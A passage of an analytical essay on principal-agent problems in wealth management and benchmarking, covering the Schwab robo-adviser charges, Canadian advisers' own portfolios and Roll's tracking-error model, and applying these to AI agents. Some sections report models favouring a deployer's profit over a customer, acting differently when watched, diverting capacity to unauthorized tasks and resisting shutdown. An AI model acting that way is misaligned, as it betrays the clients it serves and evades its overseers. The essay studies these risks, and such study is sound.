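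An agent that manages only the second fund and is scored on its return would refuse those trades. An agent that manages both funds and is scored on their average return would be indifferent, because the average is still 8 percent. But if its developer scores it on the fund family's total assets, it may favour one fund without any private gain, because one outstanding record can attract more money than two ordinary ones. Favouritism therefore needs private gain only when harm to any one group of clients would lower the agent's score.

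Saving effort is the oldest example in agency theory. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, start from Bengt Holmström's 1979 model, in which the principal sees the result but not the work. The agent chooses the effort *e* that maximizes

E[*u*(*s*(*Y*)) | *e*] − *c*(*e*)

where *Y* is the result, *s*(*Y*) is the payment for it, *u* is the value the agent places on that payment, and *c*(*e*) is what the effort costs her. Suppose checking a company's accounts costs a manager a weekend that she values at $3,000. The check is worth $50,000 to her clients, but it raises her expected bonus by only $500. She skips it.

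If the cost of effort, *c*(*e*), is zero, the bonus is enough to make the check worthwhile. An agent with no cost of effort and a payment that doesn't depend on results has no private interest in slacking, but it also has no reason to work unless someone gives it one.

Kurz and colleagues model an AI system that gains nothing by doing less work. It carries out the specification it receives, and the wealth manager who deploys it pays for computing and supervision. A manager who wants to save money can tell the system to run fewer checks, and the client then gets the same shallow work she would have got from a lazy human.

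### When the firm's gain is part of the program

The charges over Charles Schwab's automated portfolios show how a firm can profit through software that has no stake in the outcome. From 2015 the company offered Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser (a program that chooses and maintains a client's investments), and advertised it as free of advisory and hidden fees.

Schwab's robo-adviser portfolios held part of each client's money in cash. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes how Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid clients. In its disclosures until November 2018, Schwab attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology", but the SEC's enforcement director said the allocation was "decided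 by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with lower returns for the same risk.

Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million was gains returned with interest, and $135 million was a civil penalty.

Schwab defended the product in a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022). It said it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some of their money in cash, and that it did not hide that it earned revenue. Suppose a client with $100,000 holds $10,000 in cash, and the bank earns 2.5 percentage points more on its loans than it pays her. The bank makes $250 a year, as much as a 0.25 percent advisory fee on the whole account would bring in.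 A client might reasonably accept that arrangement, but she can compare it with a rival's fee only if she knows about it. The SEC's charges concerned what Schwab failed to disclose, and did not treat holding cash as wrong in itself.

Applying the replacement test only to the adviser would be misleading. Schwab had already replaced the human adviser with a program that earned no commission, but according to the SEC, clients still lost money to the firm, which set the cash allocation and profited from it. To test whether that profit mattered, one would have to remove the bank's profit and ask whether the firm would still allocate as much to cash.

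### Two objectives behind one recommendation

In Kurz and colleagues' formal model of this problem, a client delegates to a wealth manager, who delegates to an AI system. The manager is therefore the client's agent and the system's principal. The system chooses a portfolio and how to deliver it, including how much review the case receives and what the client pays.

The system could maximize either of two objectives, called programmes. The client's programme picks the service that is best for the client, as long as the manager does no worse than under an agreed reference service. The manager's programme picks the service that is best for the manager, as long as the client stays at or above her own reference level. The following figures, in thousands of euros, are invented.

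| Service | Client's outcome | Manager's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reference service | 100 | 20 |
| Basic review | 108 | 22 |
| Premium review | 103 | 35 |
| In-house products | 98 | 50 |

The client's programme selects the basic review. The manager's programme selects the premium review, since the in-house products would push the client below 100. A client who receives only the premium recommendation sees a suitable service that beats the reference by 3, but not that another service would have beaten it by 8. Even the client's programme would select the premium review if the manager had already removed the basic one from the menu. The client therefore can't tell from the recommendation which objective produced it.

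For this reason, Kurz and colleagues don't think it is enough to instruct the system to serve the client. The manager's interests can still influence which services exist and how much staff time each case gets, where no reviewer would see them. They propose writing both interests into the objective and maximizing

λ × client's outcome + (1 − λ) × manager's outcome

among the services that the law and the mandate allow and that leave both parties at or above their reference levels. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the manager has to declare and justify it. In the invented example, moving from the basic to the premium review costs the client 5 and gives the manager 13. The system chooses the premium review when λ is below about 0.72 and the basic one when it is higher.

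A high weight on the client's outcome can still hide a bias toward the manager if the two outcomes are measured in different units. At λ = 0.95, the system accepts a one-unit loss to the client only if the manager gains at least 19 units. But if the specification counts the client's outcome in units of €10,000 and the manager's in units of €100, one euro for the manager counts as much as €5.26 for the client. The system would then take money from the client just to give it to the manager. Anyone reviewing the specification would have to check the units as well as the weight.

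In Kurz and colleagues' simulation, the system made eight decisions for four constructed client mandates. In six of them it chose a more expensive level of service than the one best for the client. Clients gave up between €1,178 and €2,264, and managers gained between €3,062 and €10,381. These numbers illustrate the method but are weak evidence about real advisers, because Kurz and colleagues chose the clients' preferences, the service terms and the weights. The paper appeared in a journal run by the lead authors' own institute. It is still unknown whether reviewers would catch more conflicts if both interests were written down.

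Early tests showed that language models would follow a deployer's interest against a customer's. Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a shopping assistant that should act in customers' best interests but was also "deeply committed" to the profits of Shell Oil. A customer with $50,000 preferred an electric car, and the shop offered a $40,000 Tesla and a $50,000 petrol Porsche. GPT-4 chose the Porsche in nearly every trial. GPT-3.5 chose it in roughly two-thirds of trials when the prompt said that Shell would see its explanation, and almost never when the prompt said that Shell would not see it.

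Half of the experiment's 960 prompts involved a control case, in which the customer asked for a Nazi propaganda film and the models always picked a romantic comedy instead. Phelps and Ranson regard the results as evidence of a conflict between agent and principal. But the prompt supplied the rival interest, so the Shell trials show how a model handles contradictory instructions and don't reveal a motive of its own. Both models are also long out of date.

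### Whether AI agents have interests of their own

We have assumed so far that an AI agent gains nothing for itself. If that is wrong, the agent could divert value from its principal much as a dishonest manager does. Kurz and colleagues' scheme would then need another programme, in which the system serves itself while keeping both the client and the manager at their reference levels. The manager, like the client, would see an acceptable recommendation without knowing what produced it.

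*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* includes such an interest in its model. The agent diverts capacity to the unauthorized task until the profit lost from diverting one more unit equals the gain in its proxy score. That gain is ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*), where *b* is the diverted capacity, *b*₀ is a constant, and ψ measures how strongly the agent values the score. If ψ is zero, the agent diverts nothing, so ψ plays the same role as the private interest *w* in the earlier example of divided effort.

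The model can't establish whether ψ is above zero for any actual system. To gauge its size, the paper uses plausible values that leading AI models gave when asked, and their central answers implied relatively little diversion. This method in effect relies on the agents' reports about themselves, and the paper acknowledges that identifying AI preferences would require a careful statistical design.

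Some experimental results support the idea that models have lasting interests. The paper cites a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, which found that misaligned behaviour can spread beyond the task developers trained a model on. A tendency that appears in new tasks, where nobody rewards it, looks more like a motive than a result of how one task was scored. But the paper also cites Wyse and colleagues, who found that small changes in a prompt altered how often models trained on insecure code gave misaligned responses. A manager who wants money still wants it when the client rewords a request, so a model whose apparent goal changes with the phrasing may only be reacting to cues in the text.

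Harm to outsiders also doesn't show whether AI agents valued something beyond their score, because agents that were only trying to score well could cause it too. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* gives a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of how one firm's AI agents can harm other firms.

It is also hard to tell why an agent resists being switched off. It may value its own survival, or it may resist only because it can't finish its task once it is off. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the agent a task that it completes best by shutting down. If the agent still resisted, across many wordings of the instructions and after its developer had stopped rewarding continued operation, that would be evidence of a private interest.

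## Bad decisions that managers sincerely believe in

An adviser who earns $4,000 for putting a client into an expensive fund may be cheating her, or he may think the fund is worth its price. His recommendation is the same either way. The way he invests his own savings is better evidence, because he has no client to exploit there. He probably believes in the expensive fund if he owns it too, but if he keeps his own money in a cheap index fund, he knows the expensive one isn't worth its price.

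Economists have used this method in several occupations, and the results don't always clear the experts of self-interest. Levitt and Syverson found in 2008 that estate agents kept their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them at higher prices. In a 2015 study by Bronnenberg and co-authors, pharmacists and chefs tended to buy cheaper store brands instead of national ones.

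### Advisers who buy what they sell

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) applied the method to financial advice, using records from two Canadian firms that covered more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisers earned commissions on the mutual funds they recommended, and Canadian law did not require them to put clients' interests first. Most advisers kept a personal portfolio at their own firm, so the records also show what they bought for themselves.

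The advisers' own portfolios and their clients' portfolios had nearly the same costs and results. The advisers' funds charged an average of 2.44 percent a year and the clients' funds 2.35 percent. Both groups had a net alpha of about −3 percent a year, meaning that after fees they earned about 3 percentage points less than passive investments with similar risks would have. Even after Linnainmaa and colleagues counted the commissions that advisers earned on their own purchases, the gap between advisers and clients was only −0.10 to +0.16 percentage points a year, depending on the statistical model.

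An earlier draft, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero's *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2018), compares advisors' and clients' habits in more detail. Its estimates differ slightly from the published ones.

| 2018 draft | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year's return of the funds they bought (percentile) | 60th | 63rd |
| Share of portfolio in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
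| Yearly turnover, ordinary accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly turnover, retirement accounts | 31% | 39% |
| Fees compared with similar funds (percentile) | 43rd | 46th |
| Volatility that a world index fund would have avoided | 7.3% | 8.1% |

On every row, the advisers did slightly more than their clients of what tends to hurt investors. The first row measures return-chasing, or buying funds because they have recently done well. Someone who ignored past returns would, on average, buy funds at about the 50th percentile of those returns. Turnover is the value of the funds an investor buys and sells, relative to that of the portfolio.

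Similar averages don't prove that the advisers influenced their clients, since people who like expensive funds may look for an adviser who agrees with them. Linnainmaa and colleagues therefore studied clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry. In the 2018 draft, 85 percent of these clients stayed with the firm, and 87 percent of those who stayed ended up with the same new adviser as the rest of their group, which means few of them had picked the new adviser for his views. Before the change, more than 5 percent of a client's purchases matched something the current adviser bought within a month, compared with 1 percent for the future adviser. After the change, the overlap with the new adviser more than quadrupled.

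In the published article, an adviser's own habits correlate only weakly with those common among his clients, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.31. Still, the choice of adviser mattered. Alpha Architect's *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, an asset manager's summary of the article, reports that clients of the worst-performing tenth of advisers earned 1.7 percentage points a year less than clients of the best-performing tenth.

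### Could the advisers have been pretending?

An adviser might buy a bad fund so that he can tell clients he owns it. The purchase would then be a sales expense, but under this method it would look like sincere belief. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if he chose to show it to them, so the pretence is possible but would require him to disclose his holdings.

Advisers kept investing in much the same way after they had no clients left to persuade, which suggests they sincerely believed in their advice. Linnainmaa and colleagues followed more than 400 advisers who stopped advising, nearly 90 percent of whom kept a portfolio at their old firm. These former advisers still bought funds at the 58th percentile of past returns, with fees at the 46th percentile among similar funds. Their turnover rose from 35 to 53 percent a year. The records don't cover savings that former advisers moved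 elsewhere, and those who moved their money may have been the ones who had stopped believing in their advice.

The advisers also bought bad funds that their clients didn't own, which an adviser who only pretended to believe in his advice would have no reason to do. They would have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. Advisers with large portfolios of their own would lose the most money by pretending, yet they resembled their clients in return-chasing more closely than advisers with small portfolios did.

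Commissions are a harder problem for the method, because an adviser who buys a fund for himself receives the sales commission and so pays less than a client would. Suppose a fund charges 2.4 percent a year, of which 1 percent goes to the adviser as a recurring commission. He keeps about 78 percent of that commission after sharing it with his firm, so his own cost is about 1.6 percent. Owning the fund at a discount is weaker evidence that he believes in it than owning it at full price. But if an index fund costs 0.5 percent, he still needs to expect the expensive fund to earn an extra 1.1 percentage points a year before fees to prefer it. The commissions can explain why advisers were willing to own slightly costlier funds than their clients, but not why they accepted a net alpha of −3 percent.

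### Trades that served only the adviser

The same researchers did find some self-serving trades in an earlier paper, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero's *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), which used data from three firms to study funds with a deferred sales charge. When a client buys such a fund, the fund company typically pays the adviser 5 percent of the purchase. The client pays nothing at first but owes a charge if she sells within about seven years. The charge shrinks each year.

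Once the charge for selling the fund expires, the adviser can move the client into another fund and collect a new commission. On a holding of $50,000, the commission would be $2,500, which he shares with his firm. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers did move clients when the charge expired. The new fund was almost always of the same style as the old one, so the client's need for cash or a different mix of investments can't explain the trade. An adviser who earned no commission would have had no reason to make it, so private gain is needed to explain these trades.

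Linnainmaa and colleagues nevertheless concluded that beliefs mattered more. Differences in advisers' total pay explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in how much their clients chased returns. Adding the advisers' own return-chasing raised the share explained to 11.2 percent.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because all the advisers worked in a commission-based industry. If commissions pushed them all towards active funds by the same amount, comparing them would not reveal that effect. Most of the variation in clients' behaviour also remains unexplained. The advisers' personal portfolios are better evidence, because they show what advisers did with their own money.

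The dispute affects what regulators can expect from banning commissions. In 2015 the US Council of Economic Advisers concluded that ending conflicted advice would improve returns on retirement savings by one percentage point a year. If many advisers would recommend the same funds without commissions, the gain will be smaller. Fund sellers may welcome a smaller estimate, and the published article discloses that five financial institutions provided data and C$55,000 in research support to the university where Previtero then worked. However, Linnainmaa and colleagues also portray the advisers as losing 3 percent a year for themselves and their clients, which is unflattering to the industry.

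### The homes of mortgage traders

The same question arises about the financial crisis of 2007–2009, which involved much larger sums. Banks had bought home loans, bundled them and sold shares of the bundles to investors, a process called securitization. When house prices fell, many of these investments collapsed. In emails that later emerged in lawsuits, traders called some of the products garbage. One explanation is that people in the business saw the crash coming and kept selling because their bonuses depended on sales.

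Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at the homes that 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitization bought for themselves. They took the managers' names from the attendance list of the industry's main conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and traced their homes through public property records. A home is a large part of most families' wealth, so even a well-paid manager has good reason to avoid buying one just before a crash.

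Falling prices hurt many homeowners, so the managers' losses alone would prove little. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared the managers with two groups of 400 people who had no special knowledge of housing. The first group were analysts who covered large listed companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms and probably also received large bonuses in the boom. The second group were lawyers outside real estate, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

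If the managers knew a crash was coming, some might have sold homes or moved to cheaper ones between 2004 and 2006. Since moving is costly and nobody can time a crash exactly, Cheng and colleagues also tested, less demandingly, whether the managers at least avoided buying second homes or trading up. They then compared how each group's trades turned out with how its members would have done by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. Finally, they checked whether the managers bought cautiously relative to their incomes, as people would if they expected their bonuses to end.

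None of the tests showed that the managers foresaw the crash. They increased their exposure to housing during the boom more than the comparison groups did, mainly by buying second homes and trading up. This gap was larger in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme, than around New York. In Los Angeles, prices rose by more than 170 percent between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by over 40 percent. The managers' housing portfolios did significantly worse than those of the analysts and lawyers. From 2007 to 2009, the managers also sold many of the homes they had bought in 2004–2006, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

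Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere, though such bets were difficult and costly. The managers were not subprime borrowers, meaning people with poor credit histories, so their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. The emails and the house purchases are compatible, because a trader could know that a bundle of loans was bad and still believe that house prices across the country would hold up. Pay may have led traders to sell bad loans, while a mistaken belief about house prices led them to underestimate how much damage the loans would do.

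In an earlier version of the paper, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2013), Cheng and colleagues concluded that changing pay contracts alone might not prevent the next crisis.

### Where the beliefs came from

Self-interest can still shape a sincere belief. An adviser who earns his living from active funds has good reason not to look closely at the evidence against them. He may also feel uncomfortable recommending something he wouldn't own, and buy it to relieve that discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. In either case he would pass the own-portfolio test honestly, even though the commission had shaped his view. Cheng and colleagues found that the mortgage managers were unaware of the danger, but acknowledge that their tests don't show whether badly designed pay was the reason.

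Evidence from before an adviser's career is more useful here than evidence from after it, which can't rule out that commissions created a belief that outlasted them. Some of the Canadian advisers had been clients of the firms before they began advising, and Linnainmaa and colleagues compared their investing habits before and after. They were already chasing performance as clients, buying funds at about the 67th percentile of past returns. After they became advisers, they bought at about the 64th percentile, and the fees they paid fell slightly.

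Pay could still have influenced their beliefs. Some may already have worked at the firm in another job, and as clients they had presumably been advised by someone who earned commissions. They could have picked up the belief from that adviser.

Pay can also affect who enters the profession. Someone who thinks a few index funds are enough for most savers has little reason to become an adviser who sells active funds. Suppose 1,000 graduates consider the job, and half believe in active management. If 30 percent of the believers and 5 percent of the sceptics take it, the profession gains 150 believers and 25 sceptics. About 86 percent of the new advisers hold the belief, although nobody has changed their mind or lied to a client. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that something like this happens, but they did not measure how many sceptics stay away.

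In the Canadian data, competition for clients apparently did not remove the advisers who were wrong. Advisers with more than 100 clients had a 98.9 percent chance of staying in business for another year, compared with 81.2 percent for those with five or fewer. The advisers who bought costly or poorly diversified funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than their peers. Selection can therefore fill a profession with people who sincerely make the same mistake and keep them there.

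For most of the losses in the Canadian study, the result of the replacement test depends on what the replacement believes. An unpaid agent with the same faith in active funds would still recommend them and would stop only the trades around expiring sales charges, while one without that faith would recommend something cheaper. Removing the commission from existing advisers is more like bringing in the first agent, at least until a different kind of person starts to apply for the job.

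### An error in every copy

AI agents can acquire mistaken beliefs without earning commissions or choosing a career. A language model learns from text, much of it written by people. If that text often praises funds with strong recent returns, the model may learn to recommend them, and its advice would then resemble the Canadian adviser's.

An AI agent has no savings, so nobody can check its portfolio. An experimenter can instead apply the replacement test to its instructions. In Phelps and Ranson's car-shop experiment, the experimenter would delete the sentence about Shell's profits. If the model still recommended the petrol car, the conflict of interest would not be the cause.

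An AI model can also have many more people depending on it than a human adviser does. In the 2018 draft, the Canadian advisers had about 150 clients each on average. When an adviser bought a new fund, there was a 45 percent chance that at least one of his own clients bought it in the same month, compared with at most 4 percent for another adviser's clients. Nearly all the advisers favoured active funds, but they picked different ones, so some of their mistakes cancelled out across the market. If thousands of firms use the same model, they may all make the same mistakes. Copies of a model can reach the same decision without any information about each other, unlike human managers, who sometimes copy one another to protect their reputations.

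Shared errors matter even within a single portfolio. Suppose a firm has one AI agent analyse investments, another check their risks and a third approve the trades, and each misses 10 percent of serious risks. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1 percent of those risks. But suppose all three run on the same model, and half of each agent's misses are risks the model never learned to recognize. The second and third agents add no protection against those risks, so all three now miss about 5 percent of serious risks, 50 times as many as if their errors were independent.

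Shared errors don't always make a market worse. Consider 100 human traders who each estimate what a share is worth, and let the price be the average of all the estimates. The humans' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of $10. Then *n* AI traders join them. Each one makes an individual error with a standard deviation of $4, because it has read different documents, and all of them make a shared error with a standard deviation of $2, because they run on the same model. If these errors are independent of one another, the variance of the error in the price is

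(100 × 10² + *n* × 4² + *n*² × 2²) / (100 + *n*)²

The shared error is multiplied by *n*² because it points in the same direction for every copy and so never cancels out.

| AI traders | Typical price error, with the shared error | Typical price error, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 25 | $0.91 | $0.82 |
| 50 | $0.96 | $0.69 |
| 100 | $1.14 | $0.54 |
| 400 | $1.62 | $0.26 |

The first AI traders make the price more accurate, since each is less than half as far off as a typical human. The benefit peaks at about 23 AI traders. Beyond 61, the price is less accurate than it was with none, even though each AI trader is still a better judge than any human in the market. A firm that tested one copy would see only that copy's accuracy and get no warning of this.

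The numbers are invented, and real prices are not simple averages. Traders who recognize the shared error can bet against it, which limits the damage as long as they have enough money. But if the AI traders' early success drives human traders out of the market, fewer people remain to make that bet.

A developer who finds a mistaken belief in an AI model can correct it in every copy at once, while a regulator would have to retrain or screen thousands of advisers. But Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that regulators who set standards for advisers would have to specify what counts as good advice, and a developer who corrects a model has to make the same judgment. If the developer shares the model's mistaken belief, the developer will not correct it, and clients cannot escape the error by switching to another copy.

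## Being judged against a benchmark

A manager with no private gain and no mistaken beliefs can still choose a bad portfolio if her clients judge her against an index. In 1992 the economist Richard Roll worked out what a manager does if she responds perfectly to this kind of judgment. In his model, the manager tries to beat the benchmark by a given average amount with the lowest possible tracking error.

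### Roll's result

Suppose the benchmark holds a fraction *qᵢ* of its money in asset *i*, and the manager holds *qᵢ* + *dᵢ*. She invests exactly the money she has, so her deviations *dᵢ* sum to zero. If *rᵢ* is the return on asset *i*, *μᵢ* its expected return, and *G* the amount by which she aims to beat the benchmark, her problem is to

minimize Var(Σ *dᵢrᵢ*), subject to Σ *dᵢμᵢ* = *G* and Σ *dᵢ* = 0

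The benchmark's weights, *qᵢ*, don't appear anywhere in this problem. The best deviation is therefore the same whatever the benchmark contains. When the assets are uncorrelated, the solution is

*dᵢ* = *k*(*μᵢ* − *m*) / *σᵢ*²

where *σᵢ* is the asset's volatility (the standard deviation of its return). The condition that deviations sum to zero determines *m*, which equals the expected return on the least risky mix of the assets. The target *G* determines *k*. The manager buys extra amounts of assets that she expects to return more than *m*, pays for them by selling the others, and makes smaller changes in volatile assets.

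Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Its research note *Portfolio Delegation and the Effects of Benchmarks* (2020) illustrates the problem with three uncorrelated assets. Shares have an expected return of 5 percent and a volatility of 15 percent. The corresponding figures are 1.5 and 8 percent for bonds, and 4 and 14 percent for property. The benchmark holds 60 percent shares, 40 percent bonds and no property. The table shows the resulting portfolio when a manager aims to beat the benchmark by half a percentage point.

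| | Shares | Bonds | Property | Expected return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| Manager's deviation | +9.7 | −16.1 | +6.4 | +0.5 | 2.1 (tracking error) |
| Manager's portfolio | 69.7% | 23.9% | 6.4% | 4.1% | 10.7% |
| Least risky portfolio with the same return | 46.2% | 14.5% | 39.3% | 4.1% | 8.9% |

The client could have had the same expected return with much less risk by holding more property and fewer shares. The manager buys little property because the benchmark has none, so every purchase adds to her tracking error. Keeping 60 percent of the client's money in shares adds nothing to her tracking error, however risky the shares are, because the benchmark holds them too.

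The variance of her portfolio is the sum of three terms:

Var(portfolio) = Var(benchmark) + Var(deviation) + 2 × Cov(benchmark, deviation)

In squared percentage points, these are 91.2, 4.6 and 17.9. The manager minimizes only the second. The third, the covariance term, adds almost four times as much risk but doesn't count against her. It is positive whenever the benchmark's expected return is higher than *m*, as it usually is for an index of shares. A manager who follows Roll's rule then holds a portfolio that amplifies the benchmark's movements. In this example, she gains or loses about 1.1 percent, on average, for each 1 percent the benchmark gains or loses.

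Suppose the client had instead picked a benchmark of 36.6 percent shares, 30.6 percent bonds and 32.8 percent property, which is the least risky way to earn 3.6 percent. Adding the manager's same deviation to this benchmark produces exactly the bottom row of the table, so the inefficiency came from the original benchmark rather than the manager's trades. Palomba and Riccetti (2013) describe this geometrically in *Asset Management with TEV and VaR Constraints*. In a chart of variance against expected return, the curve of portfolios that Roll's manager can choose is the efficient curve shifted sideways by the benchmark's inefficiency. Here the shift is 34 squared percentage points at every target return.

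The derivation doesn't involve a fee, a bonus or a wish to save effort, and a spreadsheet could solve it. Under the replacement test, the failure therefore recurs as long as the measure stays the same. It stops if the client judges total return against total risk, because the same spreadsheet would then pick the bottom row. The distortion comes from measuring *risk* as distance from the index. Comparing returns with the index does no harm by itself, because subtracting the same benchmark return from every portfolio leaves their order unchanged.

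The client's loss is relative to what this manager could have done, and doesn't mean that hiring her loses money. If deposits pay 1 percent, her portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.29, against 0.27 for the benchmark and 0.35 for the best portfolio with her return. The loss can still use up much of the benefit of hiring an expert. Norges Bank Investment Management finds that, in a version of the example where the manager has useful private information, a client investing alone would reach a Sharpe ratio of 0.35. Using the manager's information fully would raise it to 0.45, but a benchmarked manager with that information delivers only 0.37.

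### Holding the index as the safe choice

An investor who wants no risk can put money in a bank deposit, but a deposit is risky for a manager judged on tracking error, because the index may rise while the deposit doesn't. The manager's only riskless investment is the benchmark. The more she dislikes risk, or the more heavily her clients penalize tracking error, the closer she stays to it.

The managers who invest the European Central Bank's foreign reserves stayed close to their benchmarks in 2010, even though they earn almost nothing extra for good results. They work at national central banks and invest against common benchmarks in dollars and yen, and the ECB's Governing Council receives a ranking of their performance once a year. *Ranking, Risk-Taking and Effort* (Scalia and Sahel, 2011) reports that in 2010 they used on average only 42 percent of the risk they were allowed to take in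 dollars, and 17 percent in yen. They had beaten their benchmarks on average since 1999, so they may have had skill they weren't using.

Managers evidently don't need a financial incentive to stay close to a benchmark. But these managers still had reputations, and Scalia and Sahel suspect that a bad year hurt a manager's standing at his central bank more than a good year helped it. The ECB also holds reserves so that it can intervene in currency markets, and it may have welcomed the managers' caution.

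### Cheap shares that managers leave alone

Professional investors are supposed to correct prices by buying shares that are too cheap and selling those that are too expensive. Economists call this arbitrage. *Benchmarks as Limits to Arbitrage* (Baker, Bradley and Wurgler, 2011) argues that benchmarks discourage it in one of the largest mispricings on record.

Investors normally expect higher returns from riskier shares. Between 1968 and 2008, however, riskier American shares returned less. Baker and colleagues sorted American shares every month into five groups by their recent volatility. A dollar invested in the least volatile group grew to $59.55, while a dollar in the most volatile group shrank to 58 cents, before adjusting for inflation. Among the 1,000 largest companies, whose shares are cheap to trade, the figures were $53.81 and $7.35.

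The explanation begins with ordinary investors who overpay for volatile shares, partly because such shares resemble lottery tickets. Professionals could profit by buying calm shares instead. Suppose the market's expected return is 10 percentage points above the return on deposits. A calm share with a beta of 0.75 tends to move three-quarters as much as the market, so a fair return for its risk would be 7.5 points above deposits. If the share is cheap and offers 9.5 points, a client who cares about total risk should want more of it.

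A manager who must beat the index has reason to underweight a share that will probably lag it by half a point a year and also raise her tracking error. She would overweight the share only if it offered more than 10 points a year, which means it would have to be underpriced by more than 2.5 points. By the same logic, she may overweight an overpriced share with a beta of 1.25 until it is overpriced by more than 2.5 points. Her trades can make the mispricing worse instead of correcting it.

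She could avoid the problem by borrowing. With $1.33 in the calm share for every dollar of her clients' money, she would have the same exposure to the market as the index. But few mutual funds borrow, and none of the five largest active American share funds did in July 2010.

Managers are often judged by the information ratio, which is the average return above the benchmark divided by the tracking error. The least volatile large shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.38, the best of the five groups, but an information ratio of only 0.08. A simple strategy of buying shares that looked cheap relative to measures such as book value had an information ratio of 0.51, and buying recent winners had one of 0.64. A benchmarked manager looking for a mispricing to exploit therefore had more reason to use either of these strategies than to buy the least volatile shares.

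This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Baker and his two colleagues acknowledge that a direct test is difficult and that benchmarks alone probably couldn't make risky shares return less than safe ones. They also found that the gap had widened as benchmarking spread, by perhaps 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points a year, but the result was only marginally significant in some samples. All three researchers had ties to Acadian Asset Management, where Bradley directed strategies that invest in less volatile shares, so the firm stood to gain if investors accepted the argument.

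For the replacement test, the calculation matters more than the size of the anomaly. An unpaid program that maximizes the information ratio and cannot borrow will also pass over the calm share at 9.5 points.

### Closet indexing

Some funds charge for active management while holding almost the same shares as their index, a practice called closet indexing. The active-management fee and the index-like holdings have different causes.

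A fund can end up close to its index purely because of how clients score it, even if its manager earns nothing from the resemblance. Suppose a manager maximizes her expected return above the benchmark minus a penalty for the variance of the difference. If the penalty becomes ten times as heavy, every deviation from the benchmark shrinks to a tenth of its size. The manager in the table would then hold about 1 percentage point more in shares than the benchmark, 1.6 less in bonds and 0.6 more in property, so over 98 percent of her portfolio would match it.

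Charging an active fee for that portfolio requires someone to receive the fee. Alder, the invented fund, has $500 million and charges 1 percent, so its clients pay $5 million a year. An index fund charging 0.1 percent would cost them $500,000. If 80 percent of Alder's portfolio matches the index, clients are paying the extra $4.5 million for management of the $100 million that differs, or 4.5 percent a year on that part. Few managers can beat the index by that much for long.

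Replacing Alder's manager with an unpaid agent would not change the portfolio or the fee, which the management company sets. If an agent with no stake in the company's revenue also set the fee, it would have no reason to charge active-management fees for a portfolio so close to the index, unless it thought the small differences were worth it. A manager without good ideas should stay close to the index, and her clients are worse off only because they still pay for active management.

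Estimates of how common this is depend on how closely a fund must track its index to count. In 2016 the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, estimated that between 5 and 15 percent of European share funds could be closet indexers. Those figures are a decade old and came from screening funds' holdings and returns, which can show that a fund resembles its index but not why.

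### Why a larger bonus may not buy more research

Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer argued in 1997 that a bonus for beating the benchmark doesn't make managers work harder. Suppose a manager earns $10,000 for each percentage point by which she beats the index, and loses as much for each point by which she trails it. She chooses a bet that will gain or lose 2 points, so her pay will rise or fall by $20,000. Her clients then double the rate to $20,000 a point. If she was comfortable with her previous risk, she halves the bet. Her pay still rises or falls by $20,000, so she has no more reason than before to research the bet.

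The algebra is short. Let *b* be the rate of pay, *d* the size of the bet, *g* its expected gain per unit and *s* the standard deviation of that gain. If *γ* measures her dislike of risk, she maximizes

*bdg* − (*γ*/2)*b*²*d*²*s*²

She does best by choosing *d* so that *bd* equals *g*/(*γs*²). If *b* doubles, she halves *d*. The bet is then worth *g*²/(2*γs*²) to her, which doesn't depend on *b*. Research that improves her information raises this value, but paying her at a higher rate doesn't change what the research is worth to her.

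The result depends on the manager being free to resize the bet, so it weakens if the mandate limits what she can hold. According to Norges Bank Investment Management, later work by Li and Tiwari found that a well-chosen benchmark can encourage effort when the bonus cannot fall below zero.

This matters to the client only because research takes the manager effort. If it took none, she would do all of it at any positive rate of pay. The theoretical paper *Delegated Portfolio Management, Benchmarking, and the Effects on Financial Markets* (2016) also finds that the cost of information matters. When information is free, pay tied to a benchmark typically makes market prices more informative. When information is costly, such pay discourages managers from gathering it, which weakens this benefit.

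The problem Admati and Pfleiderer identified doesn't arise for an AI agent that bears no cost for its computation. A developer can recreate it by subtracting the cost of computing from the agent's score. If the agent can also scale its bets and its score penalizes variance as in the formula, multiplying the reward for beating the benchmark won't make it do more research. The cost would be part of the measure, and the agent would still have no private gain.

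### Why clients keep using benchmarks

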